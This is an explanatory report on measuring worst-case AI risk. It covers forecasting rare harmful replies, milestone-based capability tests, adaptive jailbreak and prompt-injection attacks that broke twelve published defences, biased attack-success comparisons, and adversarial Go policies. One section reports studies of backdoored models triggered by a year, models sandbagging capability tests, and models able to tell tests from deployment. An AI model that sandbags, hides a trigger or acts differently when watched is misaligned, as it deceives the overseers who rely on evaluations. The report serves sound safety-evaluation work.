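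The line also gives the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above any chosen level. In the example, about one prompt in 6.6 million is above 10%. A developer can use the line to estimate the chance that at least one of n replies is harmful, which may be high even if every prompt has a low elicitation probability. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply.

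Jones and colleagues offer an analogy with training to explain why the scores should follow a Gumbel pattern. In training, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar rule. The analogy does not prove that the scores follow this pattern, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

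### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics concerning dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers split these into test and deployment sets, then used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts would be. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

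They compared the Gumbel method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. The baseline therefore extrapolates mainly from typical prompts, while the Gumbel method uses only the ten worst. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What the method forecasts | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
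|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but the Gumbel forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900. If the 72% and the average error describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes only one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the large misses.

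Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of these forecasts used the exact-sentence shortcut. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether the replies contained a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce the information in more than half of its replies.

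The method also worked on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set a model up for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad answer with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. But a developer needs a forecast most when no test prompt has yet made the bad answer the more likely one. In those cases the Gumbel method had a smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

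### When the worst prompts are of another kind

The simulated adversaries in these experiments were non-adaptive. Each prompt was written in advance from the same general instruction, and no adversary tried something else after a refusal. The forecasts therefore apply to a large number of attackers who behave the same way. An attacker who keeps revising a prompt until it works isn't drawing from the same distribution, and may find a prompt with a much higher elicitation probability than the line predicts for any realistic number of random draws. Jones and colleagues leave adaptive attackers and other changes in the kind of prompt to later research.

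The forecast can fail even without an adaptive attacker if the small test misses a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum show this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. A program had optimised 0.32% of the prompts against the model, and the rest were ordinary attempts to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the test set then described only the ordinary attempts, so the forecast underestimated how dangerous the worst prompt in deployment would be.

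Schwarzer and Niekum identify two other sources of error. One is the shape of the tail, which may curve up or down instead of following a straight line. The other is that the highest test scores are, on average, rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line tends to give forecasts that are too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. But this tendency isn't a reliable safety margin, because the error from leaving a kind of prompt out of the test can easily outweigh it.

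The forecasts were too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts labeled "toxic" from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case in a deployment set of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

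Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes in a request's wording could shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so the probability measured for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. They still report accurate forecasts of average and worst-case harm for prompts outside the test, using extreme value theory and probabilities estimated for many test prompts. Those further prompts came from a benchmark, so the results do not show how well the forecasts would work against attackers who invent new kinds of prompt.

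Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password game, this training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

Without a safeguard, though, training for accurate forecasts can make a model more dangerous. In one version of the password game, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore uses only training signals that would lower a prompt's risk score. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to eight billion parameters. The method needed samples of the kinds of prompt that would appear in deployment, and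 it doesn't solve the problem of an attack that nobody has thought of.

### Splitting a task into milestones

Capability evaluations can also miss rare successes. Evaluators may want to know whether an AI agent could complete a long and dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure and acquiring resources. If the agent would succeed once in 10,000 tries, it will almost certainly fail in all of the few trials they can run.

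Phuong and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided each task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone, as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. An agent that passes each of four milestones 10% of the time would complete the whole task once in 10,000 tries, but evaluators can estimate each 10% rate from a modest number of runs.

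Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete. They ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When they counted every correct final answer, the method consistently underestimated the agents, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

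Agents had reached the answer without following the prescribed steps. In a crossword, for example, an agent can fill in the words in any order. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. They therefore expect the problem to be worse for complex real tasks.

Phuong and colleagues also suggested a method for agents that fail at least one milestone. At each step, a human expert picks a useful action from the model's suggestions, which the evaluators have ranked by how likely the model was to make them. Choosing suggestion number i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even choosing the top suggestion halves the estimate, so ten such steps give an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, although the model might have managed all ten without help. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated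 success on every task.

### What a failed attempt erases

In one four-milestone task reported by Phuong and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The reported upper limit on the chance of completing the task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. But a deployed agent may get many tries, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the total risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

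They consider two extreme cases. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four milestones in a row to complete the task. If the agent keeps its progress, a failure uses up only one attempt, meaning one try at one milestone. An agent that must start again whenever a website logs it out is close to the first case, while an agent that saves each finished part of a program is close to the second.

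Ten failures at each of four milestones make 40 failures. If the agent's probability of success were p at every milestone, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^40. Setting this equal to 2.5%, for 97.5% confidence, gives

> p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.088.

The chance of passing four milestones in a row is then p^4, or about 1 in 16,600. The true probabilities may differ between milestones, but unequal values consistent with the record at this confidence level can't give a higher product.

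If every failure resets the task, a successful run of four can start at any of the first B − 3 attempts, where B is the total number allowed. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

> (B − 3) × p^4.

For 169 attempts, this is 166/16,600, or just under 1%. (Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extend the limit to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted proof.)

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its B attempts. With p = 0.088, the chance of this is 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven. With the same test record, the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure resets the task, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. The next table gives the upper limit on the chance of completion in each case.

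| Attempts | Every failure resets the task | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 169 | 1.0% | more than 99.9% |

When an agent must pass four milestones and its chance of success is small, doubling a large number of attempts roughly doubles that chance if each failure resets the task, but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress. To show that an agent with a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all four, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' method needs about 1,200 failed test runs if failures reset the task and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Many real tasks lie between these two cases, because an agent can save its work at some points but not at others.

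Evaluators cannot tell from 40 failures at prepared milestones which case applies in deployment, so they have to examine the task and the system the agent will run in. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent cannot skip a milestone or take another route, but Højmark and colleagues' experiments show that agents sometimes do.

### Does the tested behaviour carry over?

Both methods rely on an assumption that their own tests cannot confirm. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The milestone calculation uses the transport assumption mentioned earlier, that no milestone is easier in deployment than in the test.

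The transport assumption has to hold after every possible history, including anything the agent has learned or stored along the way. A limit on the average success rate isn't enough. Suppose a task has two milestones, and in one deployment out of ten the agent has a document that lets it pass both. Without the document, it always fails. If evaluators test each milestone separately and supply the document in a random tenth of the runs, they see a 10% success rate at each milestone and multiply these to get a 1% chance of passing both. The real chance is 10%, because an agent that has the document for the first milestone also has it for the second.

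Small differences between test and deployment also compound across milestones. If the success probability at each of the four milestones were twice the tested limit of 0.088, the upper limit for 169 attempts in the reset case would rise from 1% to 16%.

### Failures that more effort would turn into successes

A test underestimates an agent if evaluators don't give it a fair chance to succeed. Most evaluations stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the effect of this limit. About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks became solvable only with budgets of at least ten million tokens, and some required up to 50 million.

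AISI measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the same models, the strongest tested, from roughly 2 hours to 14 on these cybersecurity tasks. No tested model completed one longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. Testers with a smaller budget would have recorded no successes, however many times they repeated the exercise.

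Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones did, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low to show much of what its successor can do. The effect is strongest where agents can check their own work, as in programming. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, performance levelled off within the usual budget.

AISI recommends testing with several amounts of computing power and checking whether scores have stopped improving. If scores are still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. If they have levelled off, evaluators have better grounds to assume that attackers with more computing power won't do much better, at least with the same tools and instructions.

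Poor tools and instructions can also limit an agent's performance. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends that evaluators make a basic effort to bring out a model's abilities, look at the failures that remain, and judge how easily more work could fix them. The result then depends less on how much work the evaluators had time to do. For example, a failure caused by a confusing tool description is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, since a user could rewrite the description in a few minutes. But evaluators may misjudge which failures are easy to fix.

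### Systems that recognise a test

More testing won't reveal a behaviour that the model shows only outside tests. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to malicious software that behaves harmlessly when it detects signs of an analyst's isolated test environment and attacks only on a real victim's computer. An AI agent with access to files, clocks and networks can gather similar clues about whether it is being tested. Training can make it behave differently in tests and in deployment for many reasons, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

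The evidence that Aonzo and colleagues cite is preliminary and comes from controlled experiments. Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a prompt gives a certain year, and this hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. In other experiments, models deliberately did worse on particular capability tests while performing normally elsewhere. Researchers have also found that a simple classifier can tell test prompts from real ones using the internal states of some leading open models. This shows that the models have information that would let them behave differently in tests, but it doesn't by itself show that they do.

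Both kinds of extrapolation are vulnerable to a model that is more careful when it recognises a test. Its measured elicitation probabilities will be too low, and so will the line extended from them. A milestone test may be especially easy to recognise, because the agent starts partway through a task with files it didn't create.

Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment and reporting the worst result. If the results differ between versions, the agent is reacting to something in its surroundings. If they match, the agent may behave the same way everywhere, or every version may share a clue that the evaluators haven't noticed. Aonzo and colleagues also suggest letting the agent use realistic copies of production tools while blocking any action that would do irreversible damage, and repeating the tests at unpredictable times after release.

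## Testing with attackers who adapt to the system

The attackers in Jones and colleagues' forecasts never reacted to a refusal. Real attackers can study a defence before they choose an attack, for example by reading about a new filter and sending a few messages to see which it blocks.

A test with a fixed set of attacks reverses this order. The attacks come first, often from papers about older models, and the developer builds the defence with those attacks in view. Write s(D, A) for the success rate of attack A against defence D. The fixed test measures s(D, A₀) for an attack A₀ that somebody chose before D existed, whereas an attacker who moves second can look for the attack that works best against D:

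> max over A of s(D, A) ≥ s(D, A₀).

The fixed test can therefore understate what the best attacker would achieve, and it doesn't show by how much. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know its design and have plenty of computing power. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works.

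In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the defended system's responses, and uses the most promising attempts to write new ones. If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, the search is close to random guessing until the first success. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade each failed attempt from 1 to 10, so that the search could build on near misses.

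### Image defences that passed their own tests

Researchers learned to distrust fixed tests while studying image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Attackers usually find one by computing a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then changing the pixels to increase that error.

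*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Standard attacks failed because they need the gradient to find adversarial examples, but those examples still existed, and attacks designed for these defences could find them.

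Two years later, many researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own.

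Researchers also made a checklist of five signs that often accompany obfuscated gradients, and treated a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still seem strong only because its gradients are useless to an attacker.

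Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that image researchers typically studied a clearly defined class of attacks, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and a clearly defined failure, a wrong label. An attacker on a language model can usually write anything, and people disagree about which replies are harmful. Gradients are also less useful for attacking text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. People still outperform automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models, although automated attacks on image classifiers consistently beat human ones.

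### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. (They published the preprint in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues also have the paper in the 2026 USENIX Security conference.) The defences were of four kinds:

- Three add instructions to the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request.
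- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four use a separate filter to detect attacks.
- Two run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The attackers had different levels of access. For one defence, Nasr and colleagues used gradients, which require the model's weights. Their other automated attackers used the system's responses and, against filters, the filter's confidence score. One attacker was a language model that improved through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that come closer to success. Another was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries in each scenario.

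More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96%. The table compares the success rates of AgentDojo's standard attack and the search against two models, on a subset of 80 cases.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: standard attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
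|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The standard attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences to that model and ran the standard attack would have recorded a 0% attack success rate that had nothing to do with the defence.

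Some defences helped a little. Spotlighting reduced the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. Their description is about right for Gemini, and they expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without the filter.

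Knowing the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the hidden check, and in 95% when Nasr and colleagues supplied the details.

They left out CaMeL and similar designs because injected text cannot change the agent's plan, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most scenarios. A fair test of these designs needs tasks in which untrusted data influences what the agent does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for such tests, with an attacker who knows the policies. According to the paper, the outcome under a strong, optimised attack is still unknown.

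### What people found that the search missed

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competitors beat every challenge. They could watch the agent work but didn't know which defence, if any, they were facing.

The competitors and the automated search attacked the same system in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, but only three people attempted all of them. One of the three beat the search, with 75%, and the other two did worse.

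Even in the challenges that people beat, most submissions failed. For instance, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. A report could truthfully give the attack success rate as 0.2%, counting submissions, or as 100%, counting challenges. The second figure is the relevant one for robust safety because an attacker needs only one successful submission.

### More attempts or better ones?

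The same difference in counting affects the table above. The standard attack uses a single template, while the search counts as successful if any of its 800 queries works. Some of the gap might come from the number of attempts rather than adaptation. Separating the two effects requires giving adaptive and non-adaptive attackers the same number of attempts.

Jain, Hartmann and Li did this as part of a larger experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026). They wrote 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that has another user's password in its context and must not reveal it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered everything from earlier rounds, but the defender started each round afresh, like a chatbot in a new conversation. The table gives the share of battles the attacker had won by each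 round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the battles ended after 15 rounds, a limit Jain and colleagues had chosen to limit computation. (The abstract on the ICML conference's website gives slightly higher figures after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) *AgentLAB* (2026) found the same pattern in attacks that spread a harmful task over several turns. With five turns, one type of attack succeeded against GPT-4o about 80% of the time.

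In the comparison with equal budgets, every attacker had 15 attempts. Those that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. Those that could not won none, although with only 36 battles their true win rate could still be almost 10%. Two of the 13 wins are debatable because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

Jain and colleagues then replayed 62 successful sequences of attack messages. The sequences worked again 67% of the time against the model they had originally succeeded against, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. An attack set collected from one system is therefore a weak test of another, even if nobody has designed a defence against those particular attacks.

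The result also depends on which model attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 2.9% of its battles against GPT-5.4 and 14.3% against another copy of itself. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, but they used three times as many battles.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers often cite attack success rates to show that a new model is safer than an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such comparisons don't support the conclusion. In their account, the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Studies of jailbreaks make a mistake similar to comparing the two-year survival rate under one medical treatment with the three-year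 rate under another.

One of their examples is a study in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 replies to each harmful request and selected the one that looked most harmful, while the older method got a single reply. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in 392 is

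> 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

So the new method might have scored much higher even if each of its attempts was no better.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, and the best had an 88% success rate against Llama 2 7B. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same model the requests without any jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a jailbreak method that gets many tries should at least beat plain repetition.

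Even when two studies count successes in the same way, the requests they test may not all be harmful. Some of the "harmful" requests in Chu and colleagues' set ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in the political activities category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, clearly would not for two, and was borderline for seven. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

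The judge can also create a difference between two equally safe systems. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. On average,

> reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α).

Suppose α is 50% for both systems. If the judge has t = 76% and f = 16% on the first system's replies, the reported rate is 46%. If it has t = 90% and f = 30% on the second system's, the reported rate is 60%. The judge classifies 80% of the replies correctly in both cases, so its overall accuracy does not reveal that the comparison is biased. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

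Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that looks only for examples of failure. A single genuine example still refutes a claim of robust safety. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. They warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks.

### What a failed search shows

When a search fails, the result is much narrower than a claim of robust safety:

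> this searcher, with this budget and this scoring rule, found no successful attack.

Nasr and colleagues say that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". There may still be an attack that the searcher couldn't think of or wouldn't write. Jain and colleagues note that language models sometimes refuse to produce attacks, so a model used as an attacker may leave out the strategies that a criminal would try.

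The scoring rule may also miss successful attacks. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, a compliance assistant had to keep a vendor assessment confidential. Their main rule checked one field of the output and found no leaks by Claude Opus 4.6 in 15 battles. A broader rule that searched the whole output flagged 11 of the 15, though some replies flagged by such rules only repeat what the attacker wrote. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case where a defence blocks every reply that the test's judge would classify as harmful. Such a defence always gets a perfect score, even if the judge misses many harmful replies.

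A stronger attacker does not expose every fault in a test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what text a guardrail can read during scoring. The testers kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same and changed only the text in one internal slot. Depending on that text, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none.

Some failed searches are more informative than others. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence for AI agents and tests it on 61 AgentDojo cases, using an attack adapted from that of Nasr and colleagues. Raising the budget from 200 to 500 queries per case made the attack noticeably more successful against earlier defences but no more successful against AttriGuard. This makes it less likely that the attack was too weak or stopped too soon.

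But a search can also stop improving because it no longer generates new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, yet people broke the system in the scenarios where the search had failed. AttriGuard's result also comes from its own inventors. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences whose inventors had already run adaptive tests on them.

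### How much repeated failure should count

According to Nasr and colleagues, people in computer security and cryptography consider a defence robust when the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably get past it. Failed attacks prove nothing about untested ones, but people have good reason to trust a system that many capable attackers have tried and failed to break.

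A failed attack is better evidence of safety if the same attackers rarely miss a weakness that exists. Nasr and colleagues' 29 shared scenarios give a rough miss rate for their search of 31%, since people broke all 29 and the search broke only 69% of them. Suppose someone thinks a new defence is 90% likely to be breakable in a similar scenario, which is a reasonable starting point after twelve out of twelve defences were broken. If the search fails, and would never report a false success, the odds that the defence is breakable drop from 9 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1 (9 × 0.31), or a 74% probability. A second search with the same miss rate would lower this to 46% if its misses were independent of the first's, but two similar searches will probably miss the same weaknesses.

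The competitors' miss rate is harder to estimate. They broke all of the roughly 20 scenarios that the search broke, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on their miss rate. But those were presumably the easier scenarios, and nobody knows how many weaknesses both the competitors and the search would miss.

Failed attempts are strong evidence only if the same attackers have a record of breaking comparable systems and not breaking sound ones, which Kaur calls discrimination. The attackers also need to know how the defence works, as the MELON result shows. A mixed group is better than a larger group of similar attackers, and outsiders who are paid for a success are more convincing than the defence's inventors. Testers should report the success rate at several budgets, as Jain and colleagues did, and have people read a sample of the supposed failures.

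The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining adaptive attacks with a held-out set that the defence's developers have never seen. The held-out set tests whether the defence works beyond its training examples, and the adaptive attacks test whether it has merely moved the weakness elsewhere.

The same amount of testing also supports a narrow claim better than a broad one. A hundred experts can try a larger share of the ways to make one tool send one file than of the ways to get harmful text out of a chatbot. Rando and colleagues similarly advise researchers who want to understand attacks scientifically to concentrate on small, well-defined problems, because they can measure progress on them. To estimate the risk when testers fail to break a system, a developer also has to judge how much effort real attackers would make.

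The evidence also gets weaker over time. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without announcing it, so the model that withstood an attack in March may not be the one people are using in June. Attackers may also have better models by then.

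## Trained opponents in games

Board games are a cleaner test of worst-case behaviour than language models, because the rules define every move an opponent can make and the bad event is a loss. In small games, researchers can also calculate the worst case exactly and check how close a trained attacker comes to it.

### The best response

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for £1 a game. One plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table shows what the other earns on average by always making the same move.

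| Opponent's move | Calculation | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 × £0 − 0.25 × £1 + 0.25 × £1 | £0 |
| Paper | 0.5 × £1 + 0.25 × £0 − 0.25 × £1 | 25p |
| Scissors | −0.5 × £1 + 0.25 × £1 + 0.25 × £0 | −25p |

As long as the player keeps choosing at random in the same proportions, an opponent who mixes moves earns a weighted average of these three figures. The three calculations therefore cover every possible opponent, and none can earn more than 25p a game from her on average. A test against ordinary opponents could easily miss this weakness, because on average someone who chooses all three moves equally often breaks even against her and someone who favours scissors loses.

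Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the general definitions. The best response to a player is the opponent's strategy that gives the player the lowest average result. The value of a game is the average result that optimal play guarantees, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Then

> exploitability = value of the game − the player's average result against the best response.

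The player who favours rock has an exploitability of 0 − (−25p) = 25p. If she chose each move a third of the time, her exploitability would be zero. In games where the two sides have different roles, Timbers and colleagues average exploitability over both roles.

### Why a trained opponent gives only a lower bound

Finding the exact best response means working through the whole game. This is barely feasible for one form of two-player poker, with about 10^14 decision points, and hopeless for Go. Timbers and colleagues instead keep the player fixed and train a program to beat it. The best response does at least as well as the trained opponent, so

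> exploitability ≥ value of the game − the player's average result against the trained opponent.

If training in the rock-paper-scissors example stopped at an opponent who played paper 60% of the time and rock 40%, that opponent would earn 15p a game. The tester would know that the exploitability was at least 15p, but not that it was 25p.

Timbers and colleagues measured this shortfall in games where they knew the most an opponent could win. In Leduc poker, a very small version of the game, a neural network trained to beat a player who moves at random won 86% of the possible amount. In a much larger poker game, against a player who always matches the other's bet, the trained opponent won only 69%, while an older method that uses a poker-specific rule of thumb won 99%. Against a random player in that same larger game, the trained opponent won 99% and the older method 65%. A tester can run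 both methods and keep the higher figure, but in a game too large to solve, nobody knows how far that figure is below the maximum.

A strong player may also win far less from an opponent than is possible. At Leduc poker, CFR+, an algorithm that approaches optimal play, won an average of 0.72 points a game from a weaker program. The best response, meaning the strategy that wins the most against that program, would have won about 2.4. CFR+ is designed to be hard to exploit, so it doesn't target the program's mistakes.

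In chess and Go, exploitability alone is not very informative. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. The difficulty of training an opponent that wins is a more informative measure.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096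 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The attackers could make only legal moves. During training they could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training had used. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. Testing the patch against only that attacker would have made the problem look solved.

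Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched program. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, or 10% by a later estimate. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take KataGo over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

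The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Human amateurs easily avoid this mistake, and they beat the attacker because it is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a program.

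### Why playing strength did not predict the worst case

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. These players can't be ranked by strength, just as rock, paper and scissors can't. Researchers had argued earlier that such cycles become rare among strong players in games like Go, so KataGo's results against strong opponents seemed to be good evidence about its worst-case performance.

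KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and a program and its copy have the same blind spots. If neither tries to capture a large ring of stones, the training games contain few examples that would teach the program to defend one. In theory, self-play can lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but this result applies to idealised forms of it.

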